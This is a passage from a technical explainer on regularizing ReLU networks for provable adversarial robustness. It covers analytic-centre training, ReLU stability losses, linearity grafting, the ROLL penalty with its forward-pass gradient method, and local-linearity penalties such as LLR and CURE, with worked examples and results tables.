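In the three-unit example, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ region margins at (1, 0.5) are 0.1 and 0.075, and the decision margin is 0.15 in every norm. The ratio of the two region margins is 4/3, so α is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.0949. This is exactly the ℓ2 region margin, although the calculation used only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins.

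### Placing an input at the centre of its region

*Provable Robustness by Geometric Regularization of ReLU Networks* proposes drawing each training point towards the analytic centre of its polytope. The analytic centre is the point that maximizes the product of the distances to all the boundaries, or equivalently the sum of the logarithms of those distances. The training images are fixed, so the weights have to change to place the boundaries more evenly around each image.

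The logarithm's derivative is 1 divided by the distance, so the nearest boundary gets the strongest push and every other boundary gets a weaker one. At (1, 0.5), the pushes in ℓ2 are about 10.5 for the third unit and 2.8 for each of the others. MMR's hinge instead pushes all boundaries inside the threshold equally and does not push those beyond it.

A region does not always have an analytic centre. The region around (1, 0.5) extends forever in the direction (2, 1), and an input moving that way gets further from all three boundaries, so the product of its distances to them has no maximum. For images, treating the limits on pixel values as extra boundaries makes every region finite.

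The analytic centre also depends on hyperplanes that don't touch the region, because their distances enter the product too. An input can be at the centre of a tiny region, so being central is not enough for a certificate. A penalty that measures only how far an input is from the centre would need another term to make the region larger.

### Penalizing ReLUs that could switch

MMR measures distances exactly inside one linear region but doesn't account for how units behave once the input leaves it. Xiao and colleagues instead fix an ℓ∞ radius ε, estimate which ReLUs could switch within it, and penalize those units with a ReLU stability loss.

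The estimate uses interval arithmetic. Each input coordinate can vary by ε in either direction. The upper bound u on a pre-activation is the sum of the positive weights times the previous layer's upper bounds, the negative weights times its lower bounds, and the bias. Swapping the upper and lower bounds in this sum gives the lower bound l. The ReLU sets any negative bound to zero before the next layer's bounds are calculated.

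If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable. A penalty could in principle use just the signs, but their derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so training would get no signal from them. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute for each unit:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

When a unit's interval crosses zero, u·l is negative. The penalty is close to 1 when u·l is −4, zero when u·l is −1, and −0.76 when u·l is 0. The penalty approaches −1 as a unit becomes more firmly on or off.

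The penalty's formula gives it two weaknesses. Its slope is steepest when u·l is −1 and only about 1% as steep at −4, so the penalty has almost no effect on a unit whose interval extends far on both sides of zero. Unlike MMR, the penalty also depends on the scale of the pre-activation. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 moves no boundary, but it changes a u·l of −1 to −0.01 and lowers the penalty from 0 to −0.76.

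The penalty did more than rescale units in Xiao's MNIST experiments. At a radius of 0.1, it reduced the average number of unstable ReLUs per image from 278 to 101, as measured with an exact verifier.

#### How loose bounds affect the penalty

Interval arithmetic treats the units in a layer as if they could all take their worst values at once. In the three-unit example, take ε = 0.06 around (1, 0.5). The first two pre-activations can each vary from 0.38 to 0.62. Combining the worst values of both gives the third unit a range of −0.06 to 0.66, so it looks unstable. But the first two units depend on the same inputs and cannot both take their worst values at once. The third unit's true range is 0.06 to 0.54, so it is stable.

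Xiao and colleagues tighten the bounds by using units that are certain to stay on. Such a unit outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so its weights can be multiplied into those of the next layer, and shared terms cancel. In the example, both first-layer units stay on, so this method gives the third unit's exact range. The penalty on the unit is then −0.77, compared with −0.74 under the naive bounds.

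The difference becomes much larger in deeper layers. The table shows the average number of ReLUs per image that each method classed as unstable in Xiao's MNIST networks, at a radius of 0.1. All three methods agree on the first layer.

| Network and layer | Exact verifier | Improved bounds | Naive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty, second layer | 185.3 | 186.0 | 188.4 |
| Without the penalty, third layer | 31.7 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
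| With the penalty, second layer | 64.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| With the penalty, third layer | 14.7 | 19.0 | 33.5 |

Interval bounds classify some stable ReLUs as unstable, but never the reverse. The penalty therefore reaches every unstable unit, but it also restricts some stable ones for no benefit.

Tighter bounds take more memory and time to compute, because the improved method multiplies matrices together where the naive one only multiplies matrices by vectors. Xiao and colleagues had to use the naive bounds for their larger networks. On the smaller MNIST network, training with naive bounds left 158 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with 101 for improved bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, naive bounds left fewer than improved bounds (170 versus 234), but the network trained with them also had lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, improved bounds left fewer (54 versus 278), but the network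 trained with them was less accurate. Tighter bounds therefore don't guarantee fewer unstable ReLUs, and a lower count may come with lower accuracy.

### Replacing ReLUs with linear units

Xiao and colleagues took the more drastic step of deleting the boundaries of ReLUs that rarely switched. They replaced a unit with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function, which passes on the pre-activation unchanged, if it was off for fewer than 10%. This reduced the number of unstable ReLUs per image in their MNIST network from 503 to 278 before they added the stability loss.

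*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to units that switch often, replacing each one's ReLU with a·z + b, where z is the pre-activation and the slope a and intercept b are trained separately for each unit. Ordinary pruning is the special case where a and b are fixed at zero. Grafting removes a unit's activation boundary entirely, whereas a penalty only moves boundaries away from the training inputs.

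The method has four steps:

1. Train a network with a fast form of adversarial training.
2. Rank the hidden units by the number of images for which they are unstable, and separately by how much they matter to the network, using for instance the size of the gradient at each unit's output.
3. Replace the ReLUs that score high on instability and low on importance.
4. Continue training the network, including the new slopes and intercepts, to recover accuracy.

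The selection score is γ times the instability rank minus the importance rank, with both ranks scaled between 0 and 1. Here γ sets the weight on instability, whereas in MMR it is a distance threshold. To graft 20% of the units, Chen and colleagues choose them in four batches of 5%, lowering γ from 2 to 1.5, then 1, then 0. They therefore favour very unstable units in the early batches and take the least important remaining units in the last.

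Grafting was partly motivated by the amount of training that certified methods require. Chen and colleagues cite certified training methods that needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 100 to 200 for ordinary adversarial training. Grafting begins with ordinary adversarial training.

Deleting a boundary can make robustness easier to prove while reducing the robustness itself. In the three-unit example, replacing the third ReLU with the identity raises the region margin at (1, 0.5) from 0.095 to 0.354 and leaves the decision margin at 0.15, so the theorem's exact case now applies. The certified radius rises from 0.095 to 0.15, but the true distance to a change of class falls from 0.212 to 0.15. This is because the original unit switched off just before the score difference reached zero, which kept the prediction at class A over a greater distance. Further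 training of the slope and intercept might restore the lost robustness, so the network before grafting should be compared with the retrained one.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, explain why grafting helps verifiers. Many verification programs enclose an unstable ReLU between two straight lines, and the gap between the lines adds error to every later bound. If the pre-activation can range from −0.3 to 0.9, the upper line is 0.225 above the ReLU's true output when the pre-activation is zero. A linear unit needs no enclosure, so it adds no error of its own.

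Han and Kim therefore graft unstable units that matter a lot, because these spread the most error, whereas Chen and colleagues graft ones that matter little, to protect accuracy. Han and Kim work backwards from the last hidden layer, where they choose units by instability alone. In each earlier layer, they multiply the width of a unit's interval by the size of its weight to each selected unit in the next layer, and score the unit by the largest product over those units and a set of inputs. They first graft the 15% with the highest scores, considering only units among the 80% most unstable in the network, and fill the remaining places by instability. Grafting these units removes important nonlinearities, which leaves more for the later training to repair.

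Han and Kim also state that grafting unstable units with slopes of at most 1 cannot increase the local Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change within the allowed radius. This can be false when units cancel each other. Suppose two ReLUs have the same pre-activation x and outgoing weights 1 and −1, so their combined output is always zero. Replacing the second ReLU with the identity gives max(0, x) − x, which has slope −1 whenever x is negative, so the constant rises from 0 to 1. The statement is more plausible for the upper bounds that a verifier computes, since those often don't account for such cancellations.

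For the ReLUs that remain, Han and Kim add a penalty called the slope loss, based on s = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line around an unstable ReLU. The slope s is near 1 for a unit that is almost always on and near 0 for one that is almost always off. Rescaling the unit doesn't change s, which avoids one weakness of Xiao's loss. The loss is meant to move s away from 1/2 towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. But the formula they give, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), is 1 at s = 1 and falls to 0.04 at s = 0, so minimizing it would push every unit towards off. Replacing (1 − s) with (1 − 2s) would fix this, because the loss would then peak at s = 1/2 and be equally low at 0 and 1.

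## A penalty for gradients that stay constant, and how to compute it

MMR uses an exact ratio for the distance to each boundary. ROLL, the penalty from Lee and colleagues, starts from the same ratio but splits it into two simpler terms. This makes the penalty smoother and allows a computation method that works even for large photographs.

### From the smallest margin to ROLL

The most direct way to enlarge a region is to reward the distance to its nearest boundary. Writing zⱼ for the pre-activation of hidden unit j at a training input, the total loss would be the sum over training inputs of

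classification loss − λ · min over j of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖₂

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Lee and colleagues call this objective rigid. The minimum gives a training signal to only one unit per input, and having the gradient norm in the denominator makes the reward very uneven. For a unit with a pre-activation of 0.3, cutting the gradient norm from 3.2 to 3.1 adds 0.003 to the distance, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 1.5.

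The reward also has no upper limit. If training raises every hidden unit's bias by a large amount, all the units switch on and every boundary moves far from the data, while the next layer's biases can cancel the effect on the output. The network is then only a linear classifier, but the loss keeps falling as the biases grow. MMR avoids this problem because its hinge gives no further reward once a margin reaches the threshold.

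The derivation of ROLL begins by fixing the scale of each unit, which is free to vary as long as the outgoing weights compensate. For each unit j, we can divide the incoming weights and bias by the smallest value of |zⱼ| over the training set, and multiply the outgoing weights by the same number. Every pre-activation is then at least 1 in size at every training input, and the margins don't change. Requiring |zⱼ| ≥ 1 therefore doesn't change the best achievable value of the original problem, provided that some best solution has no pre-activation of exactly zero at a training input.

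With that requirement in place, a unit's distance is at least 1/‖∇zⱼ‖₂, so training can maximize this simpler lower bound. Making the smallest 1/‖∇zⱼ‖₂ as large as possible means making the largest ‖∇zⱼ‖₂² as small as possible. A squared norm is smooth and cannot fall below zero, so the loss can no longer fall forever. The last step softens the requirement on |zⱼ| into a hinge with weight C, which gives

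max over j of [ ‖∇zⱼ‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ|) ]

This expression still depends on a single unit, so Lee and colleagues average the bracketed term over the γ percent of units for which it is largest, much as Croce and colleagues average over several nearby boundaries. This average is the ROLL penalty, which is added to the classification loss with weight λ during training.

In the three-unit network, the values at (1, 0.5) with C = 1 are:

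| Unit | Squared gradient norm | Hinge term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 10 | 0.7 | 10.7 |

The average over all units is 5.23. If γ selected only the worst third of the units, the penalty would be 10.7.

On MNIST, higher values of γ made the results less sensitive to λ and C, and Lee and colleagues ended up using all the units. This avoids sorting the units and, as explained below, allows an estimate that takes much less computation. Using all the units may also strengthen the effect, since gradients in one layer are built from those in the layer before, so shrinking some tends to shrink the others.

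### A support vector machine without labels

The bracket in the ROLL formula closely resembles the loss of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. For weights w, bias b and labels y of +1 or −1, a support vector machine minimizes

‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

ROLL uses |zⱼ| where this formula has y(w·x + b). The absolute value makes the label unnecessary, because a point far enough from the boundary counts as safe on either side. Transductive support vector machines, which learn partly from unlabelled data, treat their unlabelled points the same way.

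Each hidden unit can be seen as a linear classifier that separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't. ROLL encourages every input to be far from the boundary, on either side. The analogy is exact in the first layer, but in later layers a unit's gradient depends on the activation pattern, so the unit is a different linear classifier in each region.

Without the labels, the hinge is highest at a pre-activation of zero and slopes down on both sides, so it pushes a pre-activation of 0.01 up and one of −0.01 down. The side a unit settles on for a given input can therefore depend on where it started.

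### Smaller gradients as well as larger regions

ROLL penalizes large gradients directly, whether or not reducing them moves a boundary. The two earlier changes both enlarged the region around (1, 0.5), but they lower ROLL by different amounts. Raising the second-layer bias from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers it only from 5.23 to 5.17, because the third unit's gradient stays the same. Changing that unit's weight on the second unit from −2 to −1 instead lowers it to 3.07, mostly by cutting the squared gradient norm from 10 to 4.

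ROLL can fall even when no boundary moves. Dividing the third unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, but not its outgoing weight, lowers ROLL to 2.02. The region margin is still 0.095, but the gradient of the score difference shrinks in length from 4 to 1.58.

Multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 to compensate would restore the original function exactly, and ROLL would still be 2.02. The derivation used rescaling to fix the size of the pre-activations, but the hinge only encourages that size, so training can shrink them when that lowers the total penalty. For a single training input, under the rescaling that minimizes the penalty, a unit whose boundary is at distance B contributes 1/B² if B is at least √(2/C), and C − C²B²/4 if B is smaller. Rescaling all three units in the example this way cuts ROLL from 5.23 to 0.98 without moving a boundary.

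The formula also implies that, for a nearby boundary, the reward for extra distance grows with C². That fits the MNIST results, in which raising C increased the median margin. A unit has to use the same scale for every training input, so rescaling can't lower the penalty as much when there are many inputs.

In a toy experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 units to separate two classes of points in the plane. Rewarding the exact distance enlarged the regions around the training points. ROLL enlarged regions across the whole space, smoothed the decision boundary, and produced a central region where the gradient was zero.

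Zero gradients are harmless in one such region, but Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that forcing the output's gradients to zero everywhere makes a network constant within each region, which severely damages its performance.

Shrinking gradients also makes it harder to tell whether a network has become more linear. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is a common measure of curvature in smooth networks. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* points out that robust networks have small gradients, which come with a small Hessian, so a small Hessian doesn't show that these networks are closer to linear. The paper therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, much like the scaling recommended earlier for comparing changes in gradient between ReLU networks.

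So if a ROLL-trained network is more robust than a plain one, larger regions need not be the reason. A better comparison is with a third network, trained to have output gradients about as large as the ROLL network's but without the loss term that penalizes pre-activations near zero. Penalties on the output's gradients are well established and, as described below, take little compute.

### One gradient for every hidden unit

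Both ROLL and the exact region margin require the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the input, separately for every training example. Back-propagation, the standard way to compute derivatives, works backwards from a single number, so it is efficient for a classification loss but needs a separate run for each hidden unit. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* describes the same obstacle in automatic differentiation software, which had to be called once for each unit in a layer.

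Storing the derivatives is also a problem. For a network with ten hidden layers, 1,024 hidden units in all and 784 inputs, a batch of 128 images requires about 103 million derivatives, which take up 0.41 GB in single precision. That fits on a GPU, but training also has to store intermediate values to update the weights. A network with a million hidden units would need over a terabyte for a single 299 × 299-pixel colour photograph.

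### Reading gradients off a frozen network

Lee and colleagues found a way to compute all the gradients using only forward passes. It works because every pre-activation is an affine function of the input as long as the activation pattern stays fixed.

1. Run the network on the training input and record which units are on.
2. Build a frozen copy with the same weights and biases, but replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if the unit was on and by 0 if it was off. The copy is affine everywhere, and it matches the original network throughout the input's region.
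3. Feed the copy an input of all zeros. Each unit's pre-activation is then the constant term of its formula.
4. Feed it a one-hot input, which has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Each pre-activation is now the constant term plus the derivative with respect to input k.
5. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 4.

One subtraction gives the derivatives of all the hidden units with respect to one input coordinate. With D coordinates, D + 1 inputs are enough to compute every derivative, and a GPU can process these inputs in parallel.

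In the three-unit network, all units are on at (1, 0.5). Feeding (0, 0) to the frozen copy gives pre-activations of −1, 0 and −0.2. Feeding (1, 0) gives 0, 1 and −1.2. Subtracting the zero-input values from these gives 1, 1 and −1, the units' derivatives with respect to x₁. Feeding (0, 1) gives 0, −1 and 2.8, and the same subtraction gives 1, −1 and 3, the derivatives with respect to x₂.

Freezing is necessary because the zero and one-hot inputs usually lie far outside the region. In the original network, the first unit is off at (0, 0), so the third pre-activation there is 0.8 rather than −0.2. Subtraction would then give a derivative of −2 with respect to x₁ instead of the correct −1. If the network uses batch normalization, the copy must also keep the statistics from the original pass, because the one-hot inputs would otherwise change them.

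The input gradients can be computed without a backward pass, but training still uses one to update the weights. This backward pass treats the recorded zeros and ones as constants.

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) uses a frozen activation pattern for a related purpose, certifying robustness. With the pattern frozen, it back-propagates to get each unit's gradient and runs a forward pass on a zero input to get the constant terms. This requires only the pattern, not a point inside the region. That helps when the certificate examines neighbouring regions, because flipping one entry in the pattern is easy but finding an input in the new region would take extra work.

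In a fully connected network, the gradients can also be computed layer by layer. The first layer's gradients are its weights. For each later layer, we set the rows of the previous layer's gradients to zero for units that are off, then multiply the result by the later layer's weight matrix. Feeding one-hot inputs through a frozen copy does essentially the same arithmetic. The copy is more practical for convolutional networks, because writing a convolution out as a full matrix takes a lot of memory and computation.

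Reusing earlier gradients can save a lot of computation in deep, narrow networks. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, built models that make predictions from the gradients of all their hidden units. Each layer had one unit and received the outputs of all earlier layers. For M units, reusing gradients reduced the work from order M³ to order M², or from M² to M when a GPU does the sums within each layer in parallel.

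#### Why max-pooling causes trouble

The frozen copy can handle max-pooling by recording which value was largest, but the penalty covers only units with ReLU-like activations. If a network also contains max-pooling, ROLL can push every ReLU boundary away from an input and still leave a pooling boundary right beside it, where the gradient can also jump.

Covering the boundaries that max-pooling creates would add many terms to the penalty. The standard ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has one max-pooling layer, which picks the largest of nine values for each output. For a 299 × 299 photograph, that layer would add nearly three million terms. Lee and colleagues replaced it with average-pooling before training the network with ROLL. Anyone starting from pretrained weights, as they did, has to retrain after the swap.

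### Sampling a few input coordinates

Even in parallel, D + 1 forward passes are too many for large photographs. When ROLL averages over all the hidden units, a sample of the input coordinates is enough. The hinge terms need only the pre-activations, which one ordinary forward pass provides. The remaining part is a sum of squared derivatives over all units and all coordinates, and the order of summation doesn't matter:

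Σⱼ ‖∇zⱼ‖₂² = Σₖ Σⱼ (∂zⱼ/∂xₖ)²

The method picks a few coordinates at random, computes the inner sum for each, averages the results and multiplies by D. The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. Sampling m coordinates takes about m + 1 times the memory of a forward pass.

In the three-unit example, the squared derivatives sum to 3 for x₁ and 11 for x₂, so the total is 14. Sampling one coordinate and doubling its sum gives an estimate of 6 or 22, which average 14. The noise depends on how evenly the total is spread over the coordinates. If a few pixels account for most of it, a small sample will usually miss them and occasionally give a large overestimate.

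Sampling doesn't work the same way when γ is below 100. Choosing the worst units requires each unit's own gradient norm, and a few sampled coordinates give only a noisy estimate of it. Units whose norms the sample overestimates would be chosen too often.

Lee and colleagues timed a complete training step for their four-layer MNIST network:

| Training method | Time per step (10⁻⁵ s) | Relative to plain training |
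|---|---|---|
| Plain | 129 | 1 |
| Full ROLL by back-propagation | 31,185 | 242 |
| Full ROLL by the forward method | 2,667 | 21 |
| ROLL with three sampled coordinates | 298 | 2.3 |

With 64 images per step, 20 passes through the 55,000 training images would take about 22 seconds without ROLL. Full ROLL would take an hour and a half by back-propagation and under eight minutes by the forward method. With three sampled coordinates, training would take under a minute.

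The forward method was about 12 times faster than back-propagation. The speedup would be far larger if any batch of matrix multiplications took a single step, since the forward method would then need 8 steps and back-propagation 6,000. In practice, running 785 extra inputs per image through the network takes time, and this time grows with the size of the image.

Sampling three of 784 coordinates gave accuracy and ℓ2 margins comparable to those from the full penalty. For 299 × 299 photographs, Lee and colleagues sampled 18 coordinates while searching for good settings and 360, or about one in 750, for the final network.

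### Estimates from random directions

Other researchers have found ways to estimate a similar quantity, the squared size of the output's Jacobian, with little computation. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) instead penalizes a single random projection of the Jacobian, which is a random mixture of the gradients of the class scores. On 2,000 MNIST training images, this did not reduce accuracy compared with the full penalty.

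*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) compares the estimate with the exact value more closely. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, using one or three random projections instead of the exact value barely changed test accuracy or the size of the Jacobian. The extra time the estimate takes doesn't grow with the number of classes.

Walker and colleagues add a small random vector to the input, measure how far the output moves, and divide the squared change by the variance of the noise. As the noise shrinks, the average of this ratio approaches the squared size of the Jacobian. They used this ratio as a penalty to shorten grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. On MNIST with a cross-entropy loss, the penalty cut the average delay from 2,070 passes through the data to 329.

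The noise has to be small enough to keep the input inside its linear region, or the result mixes slopes from several regions. With ordinary margins on MNIST, the noise must change each pixel by well under one grey level. A frozen copy of the network would remove this limit, since its slope is the same everywhere.

All three methods estimate gradients of the output, but the arithmetic of random projections also works for hidden units. We can multiply each hidden unit's pre-activation by +1 or −1 at random, add up the results, and back-propagate once from the total. The squared length of the resulting gradient equals, on average, the sum of the units' squared gradient norms. In the three-unit example, the possible values are 10, 18, 26 and 2, which average 14, the sum of the three squared norms.

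This estimate takes one backward pass regardless of the number of inputs or hidden units. But it is noisy, and training has to differentiate through the backward pass to update the weights. Good results for output gradients don't guarantee good results for ROLL, so the margins from training with the estimate would need to be compared with those from the full penalty.

### How much the margins grew

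Lee and colleagues computed the full penalty for their main MNIST results. They tried 180 combinations of λ, C and γ and reported two networks. One had the largest median ℓ2 margin at the plain network's validation accuracy, and the other had the largest at 1% lower accuracy. Both used λ = 2 and all hidden units. The margins below come from the 10,000 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Test accuracy | Median ℓ1 margin | Median ℓ2 margin | Middle half of ℓ2 margins | Largest ℓ2 margin |
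|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 0.0003–0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 0.0037–0.0182 | 0.1070 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 0.0125–0.0604 | 0.4345 |

Lee and colleagues summarize the gains as about 10 times at equal accuracy and 30 times with a 1% loss of accuracy. These figures fit the ℓ1 margins, but the median ℓ2 margin grew more, by about 15 and 50 times respectively. Even at equal accuracy, a typical test image had a larger ℓ2 margin under ROLL than any test image had in the plain network.

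Some test images also began to share regions. The number of distinct regions among the 10,000 images fell to 9,986 in the ROLL network with equal accuracy and to 8,523 in the less accurate one. Images that shared a region always had the same label in the more accurate network, but some regions in the other contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, which the network could separate only with a single linear formula.

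The second test used Japanese Vowels, a dataset for identifying which of nine speakers is talking. Each recording has 12 channels and between 7 and 29 time steps. The model was a recurrent network, which applies the same 512 units at every time step, so the longest recordings involve nearly 15,000 pre-activations, each with its own boundary. At the same 98% accuracy, ROLL more than tripled the median ℓ2 margin, from 0.000061 to 0.000207. At 97% accuracy, the median margin was 0.001249, about 20 times the original.

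This evidence is weaker than the MNIST evidence because the dataset has no validation set and Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the test data. They also didn't normalize the data, so the absolute sizes of the margins can't be compared with those for MNIST.

The MNIST gains are large in relative terms, but the regions remain small. A margin of 0.0092 allows a change of two grey levels in one pixel, and a margin of 0.0297 allows seven. In the tests of MNIST networks described earlier, an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, nearly 100 times the larger ROLL median. The ℓ2 radius of 0.316 in the MMR-Universal example is more than ten times that median.

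Lee and colleagues measured only ℓ1 and ℓ2 margins, but these bound the ℓ∞ margin. With 784 pixels, it is at least the ℓ2 margin divided by 28, and at most the square of the ℓ2 margin divided by the ℓ1 margin. The medians for the network with the larger margins give a rough range of 0.001 to 0.006, far below 0.1.

Region margins of this size are too small to certify a typical MNIST image at the usual attack radii, and they guarantee a constant gradient only over a much smaller distance. Any benefit at those radii must come from the network's behavior beyond the edge of the region. ROLL seems to have some effect there. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, it made gradients modestly steadier within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/256.

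## Penalising departure from linearity instead of boundary distance

MMR pushes away every nearby activation boundary, even where the network's slope barely changes. This can be the wrong target. Consider two functions of a single input that both equal zero at a data point at x = 0. Function A has slope 1 up to x = 0.001 and 1.01 beyond it, while function B has slope 1 up to x = 0.1 and −5 beyond it. B's region margin is 100 times larger, so a penalty on small margins would favour B. But at x = 0.2, A has departed from its tangent line by only 0.002, while B has departed by 0.6. A is therefore the better choice for predictable behaviour within a radius of 0.2.

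Four methods penalize this departure directly. Local linearity regularization (LLR) searches for the perturbation where the tangent approximation has the largest error, CURE and GradAlign compare gradients at two points, and ELLE compares values at three. All four use the training loss rather than the hidden units, so they don't require locating the activation boundaries.

### Slope changes that second derivatives miss

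The usual measure of curvature is the second derivative. But a ReLU network is affine inside each linear region, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the boundaries, where the slope can jump. The boundaries have no volume, so a typical input never lies on one. A and B both have a second derivative of zero at the data point.

A finite difference avoids the problem by dividing the change in slope between two points a fixed distance apart by that distance. With a step of 0.2, the result is 0.05 for A and −30 for B. With a step of 0.05, it is 0.2 for A and zero for B, because the step does not reach B's boundary. The step therefore needs to be about as long as the radius over which the network should be nearly linear.

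The loss function adds curvature of its own. For two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. If s changes at rate w along some direction, the second derivative of the loss along that direction is p(1 − p)w², where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is 0.25w² on the decision boundary and about 0.01w² when p is 0.99. So the exact second derivative of a ReLU network's loss depends on the network's slope and confidence, not on how near the input is to the next activation boundary.

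Even a linear classifier has a nonlinear loss, so a penalty on the loss's curvature can fall because the gradients shrink or the predictions become more confident, without any change in the linear regions.

### Searching for the worst violation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, wanted to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Most of it goes into the repeated gradient steps that find each perturbation, but networks trained with too few steps may not be robust. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 (eight grey levels per pixel), their networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. Four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. Within that radius, the loss departed from its tangent by at most about 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps, and by at most about 0.1 for the others.

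Such a jagged surface causes gradient obfuscation, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. This failure also harms training, because the network learns from perturbations that are far from the worst ones.

LLR penalizes the jaggedness itself. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at a training input x. For a perturbation δ, the linearity violation is

g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

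and V is the largest value of g(δ) over all perturbations within the radius. For every such perturbation,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + V

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the change in loss is the change the gradient predicts plus the error of that prediction. If B were a loss, a move of 0.2 would give a predicted change of 0.2 and a violation of 0.6, so the bound would be 0.8. The actual change is 0.4. For A, the bound and the actual change are both 0.202.

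The training objective adds both parts of the bound to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + λV + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest violation, and λ and μ are weights. Training searches for δ* by starting from a random perturbation and taking a few gradient steps that increase g. A short search can miss the true maximum, so a small measured V does not guarantee that the largest violation is small.

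Qin and colleagues also show that V alone nearly suffices, because cross-entropy is curved. If the loss is almost straight in every direction, the scores cannot be changing much, so the gradient must be small. Under a quadratic approximation, the predicted change is at most √(2V/p) plus a correction for the approximation's error. With p = 0.9 and V = 0.01, the first term is about 0.15. Even so, dropping the gradient term lowered accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

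| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LLR | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 88.1% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | LLR, 2 steps | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training, 30 steps | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | LLR, 10 steps | 51.2% | 6.1% |
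| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial training, 30 steps | 64.1% | 6.3% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly trades accuracy against robustness. The CIFAR-10 attack targeted every wrong class in turn. This would have taken days on ImageNet, so the attack there was untargeted and covered only 1,000 images.

On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chip cores, while adversarial training with a 30-step search took 36 hours. This fivefold saving applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, LLR itself used 10 or 15 steps. At 16/255, LLR lost 13 points of clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

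None of these LLR networks had linear regions, because Qin and colleagues wanted a smooth loss and so replaced the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), which bends gradually where the ReLU has a corner. The bound requires only a gradient at x, so it also holds for a ReLU network at any input that isn't exactly on a boundary. The results may not carry over to ReLU networks as easily, since softplus alone raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack from 46.9% to 49.8%, as large a gain as LLR then added.

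LLR's advantage over two-step adversarial training may also be partly due to tuning. With two search steps and no gradient term, LLR kept 44.5% accuracy, while adversarial training fell to zero. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) later reported 48.4% for two-step adversarial training at the same radius, on a smaller network and under a different attack. The paper credits a better learning-rate schedule and step size.

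### Penalizing a change in the gradient

CURE (curvature regularization) came slightly earlier and needs no search. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first used finite differences to measure the Hessian of the loss before and after a few epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training. The largest eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the most curved directions, fell dramatically.

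To connect curvature with robustness, they approximated the loss near an input by a quadratic. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the network misclassifies the input, G the ℓ2 length of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The shortest perturbation that fools the approximated network then has length at least

(G/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

With G = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is tiny, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. A matching upper bound replaces G with the part of the gradient that lies along the most curved direction, so the distance is exact when the gradient points that way. The gradient nearly aligned with this direction in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where the average cosine between them was 0.90, compared with 0.43 before adversarial training.

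That alignment is what makes the penalty inexpensive. Shrinking every eigenvalue would require gradients in many random directions. CURE uses only one direction, z, which is the sign of each gradient coordinate scaled to unit length:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

An estimate of the whole Hessian's size fell during training as well, although the penalty touched only one direction per image.

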